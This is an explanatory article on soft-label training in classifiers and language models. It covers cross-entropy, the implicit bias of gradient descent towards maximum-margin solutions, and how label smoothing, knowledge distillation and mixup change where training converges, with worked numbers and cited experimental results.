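# Soft-label training: what label smoothing, knowledge distillation and mixup share, and where gradient descent takes them

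## What changes when a classifier is trained on a soft label instead of a hard one?

A classifier is a model that sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes, for example photographs into "cat", "ship" or "truck". Each training example usually has a hard label, which puts probability 1 on the correct class and 0 on every other class. A soft label gives positive probability to more than one class. Label smoothing, knowledge distillation and mixup all use soft labels. Label smoothing moves a little probability from the correct class to the others, knowledge distillation uses another model's output probabilities as labels, and mixup blends pairs of examples along with their labels.

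With ten classes, a smoothed target might put 0.91 on the correct class where the hard label puts 1. This small change moves the minimum of the training loss from infinity to a finite point. The best-known theory of where training ends up depends on that minimum being at infinity.

### Logits, softmax and cross-entropy

For each input the model computes one raw score per class, the logit. Write z(k) for the logit of class k. Logits can be any real numbers, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities:

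p(k) = exp(z(k)) / Σ exp(z(j)), with the sum over all K classes j.

Softmax turns logits of 2, 1 and 0 into probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Adding the same number to every logit doesn't change the probabilities, so they depend only on the differences between logits.

The standard loss for measuring how wrong a prediction p is, given the target q, is cross-entropy, −Σ q(k) log p(k), with natural logarithms. For a hard label, this is minus the log-probability of the correct class. Gradient descent lowers the average loss over the training set by repeatedly computing the slope of the loss with respect to every weight and moving each weight a small step in the direction that reduces the loss.

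What does that slope look like? Put the softmax formula into the loss and it becomes log Σ exp(z(j)) − Σ q(k) z(k). Differentiate with respect to one logit:

slope for z(k) = p(k) − q(k).

The gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to a class's logit is the predicted probability minus the target probability. Szegedy, Vanhoucke and colleagues (2015) start their case for label smoothing from this formula in *Rethinking the Inception Architecture for Computer Vision*. Gradient descent raises a class's logit when the model gives that class less probability than the target does, and lowers it when the model gives more. The gradient is zero for every class only when the prediction equals the target.

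The loss also splits into two parts:

cross-entropy = H(q) + KL(q‖p).

H(q) = −Σ q(k) log q(k) is the entropy of the target, which measures how spread out the target is and does not depend on the model. KL(q‖p) = Σ q(k) log(q(k)/p(k)) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from target to prediction, which is zero when the two agree and positive otherwise. The loss is the sum of these terms, so training can reduce only the divergence, and the loss cannot fall below the target's entropy. That minimum is zero for a hard label, which is why people are used to seeing training loss approach zero. It is above zero for a soft label, so a loss that levels off at that minimum does not indicate a bad fit.

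### Infinite logits and finite ones

A prediction matches its target only when z(k) − z(j) = log(q(k)/q(j)) for every pair of classes, where z is a logit and q is a target probability. With a hard label, q(j) is 0 for every wrong class, so the ratio between the correct class and a wrong one is infinite. No finite logits can match the target, and training keeps pushing the correct logit further ahead. Szegedy and colleagues wrote that "the model becomes too confident about its predictions" and saw two problems: the model may overfit, and large logit gaps combined with a bounded gradient make it slower to adapt.

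Finite logits can match a full-support target, a soft label that gives every class positive probability. With ten classes and a smoothing strength of 0.1, label smoothing spreads a tenth of the probability evenly over all ten, so the correct class gets 0.9 + 0.01 = 0.91 and each wrong class gets 0.01. The model matches this target when the correct logit exceeds each of the others by log(0.91/0.01) = log 91 = 4.51. The minimum loss is then −0.91 log 0.91 − 9 × 0.01 log 0.01 = 0.50.

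The table follows a single example as the correct logit pulls ahead of nine equal wrong ones.

| Lead of the correct logit | Probability of the correct class | Loss with the hard label | Loss with the smoothed target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 2.30 | 2.30 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.80 | 0.98 |
| 4.51 | 0.91 | 0.094 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.9996 | 0.0004 | 0.90 |
| 20 | 0.99999998 | 0.00000002 | 1.80 |

As the correct logit's lead over the others grows, both losses fall at first. The hard-label loss keeps falling, but the smoothed loss reaches its minimum at a lead of 4.51, then rises by about 0.09 per further unit of lead. At a lead of 10, the model gives the correct class a probability of 0.9996, but the target is 0.91, so gradient descent lowers the correct logit. With a hard label, gradient descent always raises it, because the gradient for that logit, p − 1, is negative for any finite logits.

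The target gap depends on the number of classes. Szegedy and colleagues used the same strength of 0.1 on ImageNet, a photograph collection with 1,000 classes, where the target gap is log 9001, about 9.1.

A loss trained on soft labels can still have its minimum at infinity. If a cat and a ship are mixed in proportions 0.7 and 0.3 in a ten-class problem, the target is sparse, with the other eight classes at exactly zero. At the minimum, the gap between the cat and ship logits is finite, log(0.7/0.3) = 0.85, but the other eight logits are infinitely far below. With only two classes in total, the mixed target has full support, so the minimum is at a finite logit gap.

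All of this concerns one example at a time. A real model uses the same weights for the whole training set, so it may not be able to give every example its ideal logits at once. It is harder to determine which logits training produces under this constraint, and it helps to look first at how theorists answered the corresponding question for hard labels.

### Implicit bias and the maximum margin

The simplest case is a linear classifier with two classes. It has a weight vector w, and its score for an input x is w·x, the difference between the two logits. The sign of the score determines whether it predicts the positive or negative class. To simplify notation, we flip the sign of every input from the negative class, so that a training example is classified correctly when w·x > 0. The data are linearly separable if some w classifies every training example correctly.

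If w separates the data, so do 2w and 100w, with a lower loss each time. The loss falls towards 0 along every separating direction but never reaches it at a finite w. The survey *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (Vardi, 2022) considers inputs with more dimensions than there are training examples, where infinitely many directions label the training data correctly. Some of them also do well on new data and others don't. The training loss has the same limit along all of them, so that limit doesn't determine which one gradient descent follows.

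This effect is called implicit bias, the tendency of a training algorithm to end at one particular solution among many that fit the data equally well, even though no term in the loss favours it. In the classic case, gradient descent on a least-squares problem with more unknowns than equations, started from the origin, converges to the solution with the smallest norm. The separable classifier is odder because its loss has no finite minimum, so the weights don't converge.

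Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, worked out what happens instead. For any linearly separable dataset, any starting point and a small enough fixed step size, the weights after t steps are

w(t) = ŵ log t + a remainder that grows at most like log log t,

where ŵ is the shortest vector with ŵ·x ≥ 1 for every training example. That vector is the hard-margin support vector machine, a standard method that predates deep learning. Its direction is the maximum-margin solution, the one that keeps the closest training example as far as possible from the decision boundary. For almost all datasets the remainder stays bounded. The length of w goes to infinity, the remainder becomes negligible next to it, and the direction of w tends to the direction of ŵ.

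The exponential loss, exp(−w·x) for each example, helps explain this direction. The logistic loss, which is two-class cross-entropy with hard labels, is nearly the same when the scores are large.

With hard labels and separable data, the gradient is never zero, because its inner product with any w* that separates the data is a sum of strictly negative terms, one per example. Gradient descent with a suitable step size still drives the gradient towards zero, which requires w and every example's score to grow without limit.

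The gradient weights each example in proportion to exp(−w·x). Suppose one example has a score of 1 per unit length of w and another has 1.5. When w has length 4, the first example gets about 7 times as much weight as the second, and at length 20 it gets about 22,000 times as much. As w grows, the examples with the smallest margin, called the support vectors, dominate the gradient.

From then on, gradient descent adds only positive multiples of the support vectors to w, and the starting point matters less and less as w keeps growing. The limiting direction is therefore a non-negative combination of the examples closest to the decision boundary, and all other examples lie further out. When this direction is scaled so that the closest examples have a score of exactly 1, these properties are the optimality conditions of the support vector machine.

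That sketch assumes that the direction of w converges, and most of the proof goes into showing that it does. The log t comes from a short calculation. If w is g times ŵ, the support vectors have scores of about g and the gradient has a size of about exp(−g), so g grows at a rate of about exp(−g). This gives g ≈ log t, since log t grows at the rate 1/t = exp(−log t).

Soudry and colleagues also proved a multiclass version of this result, which is the hard-label counterpart of the ten-class example. For almost all separable datasets, training with softmax and cross-entropy on hard labels makes each class's weight vector grow like log t along the solution of the multiclass support vector machine, which requires the correct logit to exceed every other logit by at least 1.

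### A very slow limit

The training loss falls like 1/t, but the distance between the current direction and the maximum-margin direction falls only like 1/log t. Halving that distance means squaring the number of steps, so if it takes a thousand steps to reach some distance, it takes a million to halve it and a trillion to halve it again. Soudry and colleagues constructed an example that shows these rates are tight, apart from possible log log t factors.

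In simulations, Bao (2026), *Non-asymptotic implicit bias of logistic regression at early-stage gradient descent dynamics*, found that the direction of w turns most of the way towards its limit, the maximum margin direction, long before the length of w has finished growing. Bao also proved that rough alignment happens quickly, but the guarantee typically extends only to a cosine similarity of about √γ, where γ is the margin of the data after scaling inputs to length at most 1. For a margin of 0.25, that is a cosine of 0.5, or an angle of 60 degrees, which is better than random but still far from the support vector machine's direction.

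In *Characterizing the implicit bias via a primal-dual analysis*, Ji and Telgarsky proved that gradient descent converges much faster with step sizes that end up growing exponentially as the loss shrinks, though they concede that practitioners rarely use such steps. *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Logistic Regression* (2023) proves that gradient descent keeps the same maximum-margin limit with any constant step size, even one large enough to make the loss rise and fall during training.

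As w grows, the validation loss can rise even while the validation error falls. Soudry and colleagues showed this with a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Between epoch 50 and epoch 4,000 (an epoch is one pass through the training data), the training loss fell from 0.1 to 0.00003 and the norm of the weights roughly doubled, from 13.6 to 27.5. The error on held-out validation images fell from 12.4% to 8.9%, but the validation loss more than doubled, from 0.52 to 1.18. According to the theory, if the limiting direction misclassifies a validation example, the example's score is a negative number times log t, so the loss on it keeps growing even while fewer examples are misclassified overall.

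These numbers are weaker evidence for the benefits of margin maximization than they first appear. By epoch 400, training error had already fallen to 0.07% and validation error to 9.1%. The remaining 3,600 epochs lowered validation error by only 0.2 percentage points. The linear theorem also doesn't cover a deep network with all its layers in training.

### How far the hard-label result reaches

Real data aren't always separable. If every direction gets at least one example wrong, the logistic loss has a finite minimum and the weights converge to it. In an in-between case, no direction separates the data but the weights still diverge. Soudry and colleagues credit Ji and Telgarsky (2018) with characterizing this case.

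For deep networks, the main extension concerns homogeneous models, in which multiplying all the parameters by some factor multiplies the output by a fixed power of that factor. Networks of ReLU units (which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise) qualify if they have no bias terms. *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* (Gronich and Vardi, 2026) summarizes two results for these models. Lyu and Li showed in 2019 that any direction the parameters approach under gradient descent satisfies the first-order optimality conditions of a maximum-margin problem, and Ji and Telgarsky showed in 2020 that the direction converges, under a mild technical condition on the model. For a deep network this problem is not convex, so a solution that satisfies the first-order conditions may not be the best one, or even a good one.

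The margin here is Euclidean, which means the size of the weights is measured by the square root of the sum of their squares. A different optimizer can maximize a margin that uses a different measure of size, or norm. Steepest descent is a family of methods, one for each norm, in which each step is the best move of a given length. Li, Tang and Zou (2026), in *The Implicit Bias of Steepest Descent with Mini-batch Stochastic Gradient*, describe how full-batch versions maximize the margin in their own norm, and show that training on small batches can disrupt this. They could guarantee convergence without momentum (a running average of past gradients) in the worst case only when every step uses the full dataset. With momentum, the method gets close to the maximum margin in its norm, and closer as the batches grow.

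The optimizers used for large models are even harder to characterize. Adam divides each coordinate of the gradient by a running estimate of its recent size, plus a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Gronich and Vardi proved that, without this constant and with a quickly decaying learning rate, Adam maximizes the margin in the max norm, which measures a weight vector by its largest entry, assuming that the vector's direction converges. In *Watch Your Step*, Gronich and Vardi (2026) found that this result depends on the learning-rate schedule. They proved that with a constant learning rate and a linear network more than two layers deep, the limit depends on the starting point, and no single convex measure of size describes where Adam ends up.

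The answer changes again when Adam's stability constant ε is included. In *On the Two Faces of Adam in Separable Linear Classification*, Fan and Szepesvári (2026) showed that Adam with a small ε first comes close to the max-norm margin and turns towards the Euclidean margin only much later. If the step size decays like 1/√t, the individual updates start to look like gradient descent after about C·(log(1/ε))² steps, for some constant C. With ε at 10⁻⁸, the PyTorch default, that is a few hundred times C. The number of steps needed to get appreciably closer to the Euclidean margin grows like a power of 1/ε, so which margin describes a finished run depends on when training stopped.

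Muon, a newer optimizer for weight matrices, behaves similarly. The idealized version discards the gradient matrix's singular values, keeps its directions, and maximizes a margin in the spectral norm, the largest factor by which a matrix can stretch a vector. In practice, Muon approximates that operation with five rounds of a polynomial and adds a stabilizing constant. Wu, Mansouri and Zhu (2026), in *From Spectral to Frobenius*, proved that for linear classifiers on separable data, these changes lead Muon to the same Euclidean margin as plain gradient descent. Once the gradients are small compared with the constant, each update is a gradient step plus a tiny error, and the errors add up to a finite total. Muon's weights therefore stay within a fixed distance of gradient descent's while both grow without limit, so they end up pointing in the same direction.

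### What a finite minimum takes away

These results differ in the norm, but all of them concern a loss with no finite minimum, where the weights grow to infinity as the loss goes to zero. The shape of the loss's tail also matters. Soudry and colleagues report follow-up work in which losses with a heavier tail than the exponential, such as one that shrinks like a power of the score, did not lead to the maximum margin.

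With a full-support target, the argument fails at its first step. In the ten-class example, no weights bring the loss below 0.50, and the loss rises once the lead passes 4.51, so minimizing it no longer requires the logits on the training set to grow without bound. Examples far from the boundary also stay in the gradient, because an example that has overshot its target pulls the weights back, more strongly the further it has overshot. The influence of the starting point may not fade either, since in the proof it faded only because the weights grew without bound.

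*The Implicit Bias of Logit Regularization* (Beck, Bar-Sinai and Levi, 2026) plots the training logits of a linear classifier on Gaussian data. The logits grow without bound when the classifier is trained on hard labels alone, but cluster around a finite value when a convex penalty on the logits, such as label smoothing, is added.

Gradient descent still has an implicit bias when the loss has a finite minimum. With more input dimensions than training examples, there can be infinitely many weight vectors that give every example its ideal logits. These all have the same loss but behave differently on new data, and gradient descent still ends at one of them. If the reason it headed for the maximum margin with hard labels no longer applies, something else must determine which one it reaches.

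## Where do the soft targets come from in label smoothing, distillation and mixup?

The solution gradient descent reaches depends first on the targets. The soft part of the target is a constant in label smoothing, and comes from a second model in distillation and a second training example in mixup.

### Label smoothing: a constant added to every label

Szegedy and colleagues replace the hard label q with

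q′(k) = (1 − ε) q(k) + ε u(k),

where ε is the smoothing strength and u is a fixed distribution over the classes, the same for every input. They propose the overall class frequencies for u, but their experiments use the uniform distribution, u(k) = 1/K, which is now the usual definition.

The label smoothing formula comes from random relabelling. Suppose that each time we train on an example, we keep its label with probability 1 − ε and otherwise replace it with a class drawn at random from the distribution u. Cross-entropy is linear in the target, so the average loss over these draws equals the loss on the smoothed target. Label smoothing computes that average directly, which avoids the noise from sampling labels.

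The same loss has a second form, which is handier for theory. Szegedy and colleagues split it into (1 − ε) times the hard-label cross-entropy plus ε times the cross-entropy between the uniform distribution and the prediction. The second term penalizes predictions that stray from uniform. In logits it gets simpler still. The target enters the loss only through the term −Σ q(k) z(k), so replacing q with q′ adds exactly

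ε × (logit of the correct class − average of all K logits)

to the hard-label loss, an identity that Zhou, Li and colleagues (2025) prove in *MaxSup*. In the ten-class example with ε = 0.1, a lead of 4.51 puts the correct logit 4.06 above the average. The penalty is then 0.41 and the hard-label loss 0.09, which together make the minimum of 0.50. Beyond that lead, the penalty grows faster than the hard-label loss shrinks.

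With two classes, if z is the correct logit minus the wrong one, the uniform term is half of log(2 + 2 cosh z), which is convex and symmetric with its minimum at z = 0. Beck and colleagues use the simpler z² in their simulations of convex logit penalties.

When the model gets an example wrong, the penalty pushes the correct logit down even though a wrong class already has a higher one. Zhou and colleagues separate the penalty into a part from the classes with logits below the correct one and a part from the classes with logits above it. They call the second part error amplification. In their tests, DeiT-Small, a small image model trained on ImageNet, reached 74.21% accuracy with hard labels and 75.91% with label smoothing. It reached 75.98% with only the first part of the penalty and 73.63% with only the second. Penalizing the model's largest logit, whether or not it belongs to the correct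 class, gave 76.12%.

"Amplification" is a strong word for such a small effect. If the model gives the correct class a probability of 0.2, the hard-label slope on its logit is −0.8, and the penalty in the ten-class example adds 0.09, so gradient descent still raises that logit, but about a tenth more slowly. Dropping the harmful part gained only 0.07 points.

The first published gains from label smoothing were modest. On ImageNet with ε = 0.1, Szegedy and colleagues cut the top-1 error of their Inception-v2 network (how often its first choice is wrong) from 23.1% to 22.8%. Top-5 error, which counts an image as wrong only if the correct class is missing from the first five choices, fell from 6.3% to 6.1%. Splitting the network's large first convolution into smaller ones then cut top-1 error by another 1.2 percentage points.

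Müller, Kornblith and Hinton (2019), in *When Does Label Smoothing Help?*, collected results from other fields. With label smoothing, the word error rate on a standard speech recognition dataset fell from 8.9% to as low as 6.7%. In English-to-German translation, the BLEU score, which measures overlap with human translations, rose from 25.3 to 25.8, but perplexity got worse, from 4.67 to 4.92. Perplexity is the exponential of the hard-label loss on held-out text. A model that learns to give the correct word a probability of only about 0.9 has a small hard-label loss even on easy words, so its perplexity can easily get worse while its BLEU score improves.

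Label smoothing hardly improved the accuracy of Müller and colleagues' image classifiers. An ImageNet network stayed at 80.9%, and a CIFAR-100 network (small photographs in 100 classes) went from 72.1% to 72.7%. Calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy, improved much more. The expected calibration error, an average gap between the two, fell from 0.071 to 0.035 on ImageNet and from 0.150 to 0.024 on CIFAR-100. But rescaling the logits of the network trained on hard labels, after training, lowered the error slightly more, to 0.022 and 0.021, so calibration alone is not much of a reason to change the training targets.

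A label smoothing strength of 0.1 is still common. *Optimal Learning from Label Proportions with General Loss Functions* (2025), for example, uses it for two-class problems, changing labels of 1 and 0 to 0.95 and 0.05 to prevent overconfidence in long training runs.

### Distillation: another model's probabilities

Knowledge distillation began as a way to reduce the computation needed to run good models. An ensemble, which averages the predictions of several models, usually outperforms any one of them but takes several times as much computation. Rich Caruana and collaborators had already shown that a small model can learn to imitate an ensemble by matching its logits. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, generalized this by training a student model on the output probabilities of a teacher.

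"Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network" uses a trained classifier's probabilities as targets because the ones it gives to wrong answers contain information that a hard label leaves out. A good classifier will give a photograph of a BMW a tiny probability of being a garbage truck, but that probability is still much larger than the one it gives to a carrot.

Unfortunately these probabilities are often too small to affect training. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the teacher might give one "2" a probability of 10⁻⁶ of being a 3 and 10⁻⁹ of being a 7, and another "2" the reverse. That tells the student which 2s look like 3s, but numbers this small barely change the cross-entropy. Hinton and colleagues therefore divide every logit by a temperature T before the softmax:

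p(k) = exp(z(k)/T) / Σ exp(z(j)/T).

A temperature of 1 gives the ordinary softmax. The table uses a teacher with logits 5, 2 and 0, and a student whose three logits all start at 0.

| Temperature | Teacher's probabilities | Slope on the student's first logit | Slope times T² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.947, 0.047, 0.006 | −0.613 | −0.61 |
| 4 | 0.57, 0.27, 0.16 | −0.059 | −0.94 |
| 20 | 0.379, 0.326, 0.295 | −0.0023 | −0.91 |

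The teacher's probabilities for the two wrong classes differ by 0.04 at temperature 1 and by 0.11 at temperature 4, so the student's gradient depends much more on which wrong class the teacher ranks higher at temperature 4. By temperature 20 all three probabilities are nearly equal.

The student trains at the same temperature T that produced the teacher's targets, then goes back to temperature 1 after training. During training, the slope of the soft loss with respect to each student logit is (1/T) × (student's probability − teacher's probability). One factor of 1/T comes from dividing the logits by T, and roughly another comes from the probabilities moving closer together as T rises, so the slope shrinks roughly like 1/T². Hinton and colleagues got their best results by adding a second loss, the ordinary cross-entropy with the true labels at temperature 1, usually at a considerably lower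 weight. Without a correction, raising the temperature from 4 to 20 would weaken the soft loss about 25-fold relative to this second loss. Multiplying the soft loss by T² keeps the balance roughly the same.

The last column also approaches a limit. When T is large compared with the logits, exp(x) is close to 1 + x. If the student's logits z and the teacher's logits v each average zero, the slope becomes

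(z(k) − v(k)) / (K T²).

This is the slope of a squared error between the two sets of logits, which Caruana's group minimized, so logit matching is the high-temperature limit of distillation. In the example, the distillation slope multiplied by T² approaches −0.89 as T grows.

At lower temperatures, distillation does little to make the student match logits far below the average. Hinton and colleagues thought this could help or hurt. The teacher's training hardly constrains those logits, so they may be mostly noise, but they may also hold useful information. In their MNIST experiments, every temperature above 8 gave similar results when the student had at least 300 units in each of its two hidden layers. With 30 units per layer, temperatures between 2.5 and 4 worked best.

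The teacher in the main MNIST experiment had two hidden layers of 1,200 units. It was trained with dropout, which switches off random units during training, and on images shifted by up to two pixels. It made 67 errors on the 10,000 test images, while a smaller network with 800 units per layer and no regularization made 146. When the smaller network was trained to also match the teacher's soft targets at temperature 20, it made 74 errors, although its training images were never shifted. The baseline is weak, since an 800-unit network with ordinary regularization might also have made far fewer than 146 errors.

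In another experiment, Hinton and colleagues left every 3 out of the student's training data. The student made 206 test errors, 133 of them on the 1,010 threes in the test set. Most of the errors came from a bias (a constant added to the logit) that was far too low for the class "3". After the researchers raised it by 3.5, the student classified 98.6% of the threes correctly, though it had never seen one in training. They chose 3.5 because it worked best on the test set, which makes the result look somewhat better than it should. But changing one number can't give a network information about what a 3 looks like. The student learned that from the soft labels on the other digits.

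They also tried distillation on a speech recognizer with 85 million parameters, similar to one that Android voice search used. They measured the share of short audio frames that the model classified correctly. A single model reached 58.9%, an ensemble of ten 61.1%, and a single student of the ensemble 60.8%. With only 3% of the training data, hard labels gave 44.5%, even with early stopping to limit overfitting, while soft targets gave 57.0% without early stopping. The soft targets came from a model that had trained on all the data, so the experiment measures how well soft labels pass on what a teacher has already learned.

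### Distillation in language models

A language model is also a classifier. At each position in a text, it chooses the next token (a word or piece of a word) from a vocabulary, and the tokens in that vocabulary are the classes. Song and Zheng (2026), in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*, write the loss at each position as the same soft-label cross-entropy, with the teacher's next-token probabilities as the target.

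Much of what people call distillation doesn't use soft labels, however. In sequence-level distillation, the student trains on text that the teacher wrote, with one hard label per token. One reason, as *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) points out, is that many companies' interfaces to closed models don't expose logits. The hard-label loss, averaged over many samples from the same starting text, would equal the soft-label loss, just as in Szegedy and colleagues' random relabelling. But a long stretch of text rarely comes up twice, so the student usually gets only one sample of the token that follows it.

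Language-model teachers' predictions are often quite soft already. In *ALRA* (2026), a frozen teacher gave the token it ranked most probable an average probability of 0.543, over about 3.9 million tokens of training text. The token that actually came next got 0.421 on average and was the teacher's top-ranked token only 53% of the time. An MNIST teacher is nearly certain about almost every image, so a high temperature matters much more for softening its predictions.

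*Scaling Laws for Task-Specific LLM Distillation* (2026) keeps the 2015 recipe and applies the same temperature to teacher and student. *Let the Data Decide* (2026), which distils during continued pre-training, applies a temperature only to the teacher, and even that is optional. Applying it only to the teacher changes the solution. If the teacher's logits are 5, 2 and 0 and the temperature is 4, a student trained with the temperature on both sides should reproduce the teacher's gaps of 3 and 2, while the ideal gaps for a student trained with it on the teacher alone shrink to 0.75 and 0.5.

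The Qwen3 models have a vocabulary of about 150,000 tokens, which is too many probabilities to store and send for every position. *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* (2026) therefore keeps only the teacher's K most likely tokens and rescales their probabilities to sum to 1. The discarded tokens held very little probability, so the approximation is close, but it affects where the minimum lies. If the student's softmax covers the whole vocabulary, the target is sparse and the minimum is again at infinity. If the student's probabilities are also rescaled over the same K tokens, the loss doesn't constrain the other logits at that position.

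In on-policy distillation, the student writes the text and the teacher supplies targets for each token. Song and Zheng explain the appeal with a maths problem. After the student makes a wrong step, the teacher's own solution no longer fits, but the teacher can still give probabilities for what should come next. The usual loss is the reverse divergence KL(p‖q), from the student's prediction p to the teacher's target q, whereas soft-label cross-entropy minimizes the forward divergence KL(q‖p). When the student can't match the teacher, the two losses lead to different compromises. *Divergence controls entropy in distillation* (2026) reports that the forward divergence spreads out the student's predictions and the reverse sharpens them for every teacher tested, though with a single run per setting.

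Distillation may not need the teacher's exact probabilities. *Do We Really Need KL Divergence for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) reports comparable or better results from training the student with a signal of +1 for tokens to which the teacher gives a higher probability than the student does, and −1 for the rest.

### Mixup: another training example

Mixup changes the input as well as the label. Zhang, Cisse and colleagues (2017), in *mixup*, draw two training examples at random, with inputs x₁ and x₂ and hard labels q₁ and q₂, and train on

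x̃ = λ x₁ + (1 − λ) x₂ and q̃ = λ q₁ + (1 − λ) q₂.

For images, this means taking a weighted average of the pixels. The weight λ is a random number between 0 and 1, drawn from a Beta(α, α) distribution. With α = 1, every value is equally likely. A smaller α pushes λ towards 0 or 1, and as α goes to 0, mixup becomes ordinary training. In practice, the code mixes each batch with a shuffled copy of itself. Blending three or more examples took more computation and did not improve results further.

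Zhang and colleagues were worried that a large network can bring its training loss to zero by memorizing every example, because the loss on those points doesn't control what the network does between them. Mixup trains the network on points between pairs of examples, to make its predictions change in a straight line from one example to the other. Unlike augmentations such as flipping or rotating images, mixup doesn't require someone to know which changes leave the label alone.

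Mixup's gains on images are larger than those of label smoothing if training is long enough. On ImageNet, mixup with α = 0.2 lowered the top-1 error of ResNet-50, a standard image network, from 23.5% to 23.3% after 90 epochs. After 200 epochs, the error was 23.6% without mixup and 22.1% with it. Mixup also lowered the error of a smaller ResNet from 5.6% to 4.2% on CIFAR-10 and from 25.6% to 21.1% on CIFAR-100.

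Mixup doesn't always help. On a dataset of spoken commands, mixup with α = 0.2 cut the test error of VGG-11 from 4.6% to 3.4% but raised that of LeNet, a much smaller network, from 10.3% to 11.3%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that high-capacity models benefit most. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) lists increased training compute as a drawback of mixup, although each training step needs almost no extra computation. This may be because the benefit often takes more epochs to appear.

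The best evidence that mixup reduces memorization comes from training on corrupted labels. Zhang and colleagues replaced half of the CIFAR-10 training labels with random ones. The network trained without mixup fit nearly all of the wrong labels, with a training error of 0.64% on them and a final test error of 44.6%. With mixup at α = 32, which blends most pairs of examples in nearly equal proportions, the training error on the wrong labels was 85.7% and the test error was 12.7%.

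If both examples are cats, the mixed label is λ + (1 − λ) = 1 on "cat", which is a hard label even though the picture is blended. In a balanced ten-class dataset, about one pair in ten shares a class. Mixing only within classes would make every label hard, and Zhang and colleagues found that it did not bring mixup's gains. Blending inputs from all classes but keeping the label of whichever example made up more of the blend helped only a little. At the lower of two settings for weight decay, which shrinks the weights during training, it reduced the CIFAR-10 error from 5.53% to 5.17%, while blending the labels too reduced it to 4.24%.

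### Current image recipes

Image classifiers in 2026 are often trained with both label smoothing and mixup, usually along with CutMix, which pastes a patch of one image into another and mixes the labels by area. In *Interpolation between Convolution and Attention via K-Nearest Neighbors* (2026), every ImageNet batch gets either mixup with α = 0.8 or CutMix with α = 1.0, with equal probability, plus label smoothing of 0.1. *Representative Attention For Vision Transformers* (2026) lists the same three values for runs of 300 epochs. The *TreemapMix* (2026) experiments take their mixup and CutMix settings from recipes in timm, a widely used library of image models. Smaller projects mix fewer batches. In *Do Waste Classifiers Recognise Items They Have Never Seen?* (2026), a study of sorting household and medical waste, half of the training batches get mixup or CutMix.

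An α of 0.8 blends images much more evenly than the 0.2 that Zhang and colleagues used for ResNet-50. About two thirds of blends give one image more than 90% of the weight at 0.2, compared with about a quarter at 0.8. In 2017, Zhang and colleagues found that α between 0.1 and 0.4 worked on ImageNet and that larger values led to underfitting, though larger models and longer runs benefited most from mixup.

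Combining the methods also changes the type of target. Smoothing the sparse label of 0.7 cat and 0.3 ship with ε = 0.1 gives 0.64 cat, 0.28 ship and 0.01 for each of the other eight classes. This label has full support, so the cat logit should lead each of the eight by log 64, about 4.2, whereas plain mixup has no finite ideal lead over them. A theorem about plain mixup with sparse targets therefore doesn't automatically apply to the way people train image models today.

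| Method | What the soft part depends on | Does the input change? | Type of target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label smoothing | Nothing (the same for every example) | No | Full-support |
| Distillation | The input, through the teacher's logits | No | Full-support |
| Distillation from the teacher's top K tokens | The input, through the teacher's logits | No | Sparse if the student's softmax covers the whole vocabulary |
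| Mixup | The partner example and the random weight λ | Yes | Sparse with more than two classes, full-support with two; hard if both examples share a class |
| Mixup with label smoothing | The partner example and λ, plus a constant | Yes | Full-support |

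## Are the three methods versions of one method?

Distillation can be written as label smoothing with a learned distribution, and mixup as label smoothing on altered inputs. This algebra supports the view that the source of the soft part of the target is only a detail. If that is right, a theorem about one method should carry over to the others with small changes. It is harder to say how much of each method's benefit the algebra explains.

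### Distillation as learned smoothing

Hinton and colleagues thought distillation worked because a teacher's probabilities show which classes resemble each other. Yuan, Tay and colleagues (2019), in *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation via Label Smoothing Regularization*, tested this explanation with teachers that should have had little useful information to pass on.

One experiment reversed the usual roles in distillation by using a smaller network to teach a larger one. On CIFAR-100 with hard labels, ResNet-18 reaches 75.87% accuracy and the much smaller MobileNetV2 reaches 68.38%. Training ResNet-18 with the less accurate MobileNetV2 as its teacher raised its accuracy to 77.28%.

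They also stopped training some teachers early. A ResNet-18 trained for one epoch classified only 15.48% of the test images correctly. The table compares how much MobileNetV2 gained from these teachers and from the same networks trained for all 200 epochs.

| Teacher | Accuracy of the poorly trained teacher | Student's gain from it (points) | Student's gain from the fully trained teacher (points) |
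|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, 1 epoch | 15.48% | 2.27 | 2.67 |
| ResNet-50, 50 epochs | 45.82% | 3.09 | 2.66 |
| ResNeXt-29, 50 epochs | 51.94% | 3.14 | 3.27 |

The teacher's accuracy hardly mattered on CIFAR-100 but mattered more on Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes. There, a ResNet-18 teacher with 9.41% accuracy raised the accuracy of MobileNetV2 by 1.16 points and that of ShuffleNetV2, another small network, by 0.15 points. The fully trained ResNet-18 raised them by 1.64 and 0.68 points.

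To explain these results, Yuan and colleagues set the distillation loss beside Szegedy and colleagues' two-part form of the label smoothing loss, leaving out a constant:

label smoothing: (1 − α) × cross-entropy(q, p) + α × KL(u‖p)

distillation: (1 − α) × cross-entropy(q, p) + α × KL(pᵗ‖p)

Here u is the uniform distribution, pᵗ is the teacher's output and α is the weight of the soft part. Distillation usually computes its second term at a raised temperature. At temperature 1, the distillation loss is cross-entropy with the target (1 − α)q + αpᵗ, which is the label smoothing formula with the teacher's output in place of u. In this sense, label smoothing is distillation from a teacher that gives every class equal probability.

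Yuan and colleagues add that even poorly trained teachers supply something like label smoothing, because a high temperature flattens any teacher's output towards uniform. This step is weaker than the rest, because the same temperature also flattens the student's output. The student therefore still has to reproduce the teacher's full logit gaps, whereas the uniform term in label smoothing is smallest when all the gaps are zero. A likelier explanation is that a network has small logits after one epoch, so matching them keeps the student's logits small, much as label smoothing does.

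Sultan (2023), in *Knowledge Distillation ≈ Label Smoothing*, disputes that the two methods are equivalent. Label smoothing pulls predictions towards the uniform distribution, which has the highest possible entropy, so it always spreads them out. A teacher's output can be more or less spread out than what the student would have predicted on its own, so distillation can make the student either more or less confident.

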